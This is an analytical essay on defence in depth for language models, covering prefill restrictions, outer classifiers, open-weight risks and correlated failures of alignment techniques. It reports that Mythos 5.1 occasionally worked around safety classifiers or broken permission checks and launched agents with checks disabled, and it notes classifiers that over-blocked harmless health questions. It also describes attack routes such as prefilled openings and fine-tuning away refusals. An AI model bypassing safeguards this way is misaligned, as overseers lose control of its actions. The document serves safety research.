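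Until Claude 4.6 introduced a restriction, developers could "prefill" Claude's reply by writing its first words. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* recommended this for skipping introductions, producing data in a fixed format and keeping Claude in character during role-play. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from Agno, which makes software for AI agents, describes the same restriction on Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

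Ordinary software enforces this rule, so an attacker cannot get around it by misleading the model. The model can still start its response badly, either by chance or because of a misleading request.

Attackers can also still use earlier turns in the conversation. When a developer's request ends with text in Claude's voice, Agno now adds a user message after it. The supplied text stays in the conversation, but Claude starts a new turn instead of continuing the old one. This should make refusal easier, because most refusals in training come at the start of a turn. It does not make the earlier text harmless, as Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 with harmful earlier turns showed. Anthropic still measures how models respond to prefilled openings, which would matter again if someone obtained the weights.

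With Fable 5.1, developers can also no longer require the model to use a tool, according to Anthropic's documentation. A required tool call leaves little room for an ordinary refusal, so this change reduces outside control over how a reply begins, whatever Anthropic's reason for it.

### The same weights with and without outer layers

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers around it. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a few vetted partners can use it.

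As with earlier models, one set of classifiers blocks harmful chemical and biological requests. The new classifiers cover broader subjects, including cybersecurity, biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of rival frontier models. When the cybersecurity classifiers flag a request, the system passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 so performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on some of them. The protection is outside the weights, which still contain the full ability. Anthropic judged the cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

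Falling back to another model makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic can therefore use more sensitive classifiers, but they can become too sensitive. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The earlier version had evidently diverted many requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer, including everyday questions about health.

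Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, whose cybersecurity classifiers had a wide safety margin and still blocked some harmless work. But Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though safety instructions in the system prompt improved its responses. If a company tested only the complete product, strong outer layers could hide a decline in the model's own refusals.

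A company can also use one safeguard for several products. Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. Sharing protections saves work and extends each improvement to both models, but a method that defeats a shared classifier may threaten both. In Rausand and Lundteigen's terms, the classifier is a coupling factor between the products.

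### When someone else has the weights

Safeguards outside a model protect it only while the company controls the computers it runs on, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, says that releasing weights is irreversible. Developers cannot recall the copies or make users install a fix, whereas a company that hosts its own model can update a classifier for everyone at once.

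Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same effect, removing the interface rules, the probes and the text classifiers together. It is therefore a shared cause of failure for layers that otherwise work differently. The report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

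Developers of open models can instead try to limit what the model can do. According to the report, removing harmful material from the training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. Filtering is also incomplete, as Li and colleagues' invented world of drugs showed. Developers can also test the model on the assumption that its refusals will fail. OpenAI did this by fine-tuning its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes, and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

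*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the documentation of open models and found that it generally lacked reports or tests of resistance to tampering. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but without them outsiders cannot tell how much protection would remain after tampering.

### Alignment techniques with shared conditions of failure

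Official advice favours layered defences. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that developers were adopting defence in depth across training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring. The 2026 edition defines the strategy as "multiple layers of independent safeguards", but in doing so it assumes an independence that nuclear rules require only as far as practicable. It also reports that attackers still succeed at a high rate, and it treats society's ability to absorb and recover from harm as a separate task, much like the last of the five levels of nuclear defence.

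Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether techniques for aligning advanced AI fail independently. They compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

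They then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- **Cost:** developers cannot or will not accept the expense or loss of performance that safety requires.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models begin pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
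- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many areas.
- **Judging:** evaluating an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
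|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same with feedback from an AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models debate before a human judge | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing activations linked to concepts such as honesty | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
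| "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but does not act | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| People divide tasks among weaker models, then train a stronger one on the results | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Every condition that could defeat RLHF could also defeat the next two techniques, so adding them covers none of RLHF's listed weaknesses. All three need few extra resources because they fit the way companies already train models, which is also why they share so many weaknesses. Debate and changes to activations complement each other better, because the only condition that clearly affects both is dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though they know of no highly capable general model trained through debate.

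The table's entries are judgements, and some are shaky. In their discussion, Dung and Mai treat deception and collusion as risks for the last technique, but in their table they do not. They also count extreme capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI in the discussion, but mark it as unclear in the table. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

When two techniques share a "yes", the shared condition makes them more likely to fail together than the product rule predicts, as with Eckhardt and Lee's difficult inputs. One technique may still work when the other fails.

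### Applying the comparison to refusals

Some of the seven conditions describe refusals well. Shallow alignment is a failure to generalise from the start of a reply to the rest. Side effects matter too, since few operators would keep combined safeguards that refuse nearly every harmless request on a sensitive subject. Replies can also be hard to judge, as with the disguised ones that an output classifier could not interpret.

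Deception and collusion have little to do with a small model that refuses a plain request but complies after a bad opening, though they may matter more for capable agents. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, so the safeguards had to withstand the model as well as the user. These incidents, together with a few in which it started other agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

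The list does not include an adaptive attacker. Dung and Mai also leave monitoring out of their comparison, though they consider it promising because it works so differently from training. The same method can be extended to the layers that companies place around a model. The entries below are inferred from how each layer works, not from measurements of how often the layers fail together.

| Condition | Model's own refusal | Probe | Text classifier behind the probe | Text classifier that reads everything |
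|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply starts badly | Often fails if alignment is shallow | Can work | Can work if the probe escalates | Can work |
| The network does not register the harm | Fails | Fails | Does not run | Can work |
| Fine-tuning weakens refusals | Fails | May weaken too | May not run | Can work |
| The constitution omits the danger | Can work | Likely to fail | Likely to fail | Likely to fail |
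| Someone else runs the weights | Removable | Removable | Removable | Removable |

A text classifier that reads everything depends least on the protected model, but it still shares the constitution with the other classifiers. It may share blind spots with the model if the company built both from similar training data. The model's own refusals cover one gap the classifiers leave, because its safety training is broader than a list of weapons-related subjects. A company that let refusals weaken because its classifiers performed well would lose that protection.
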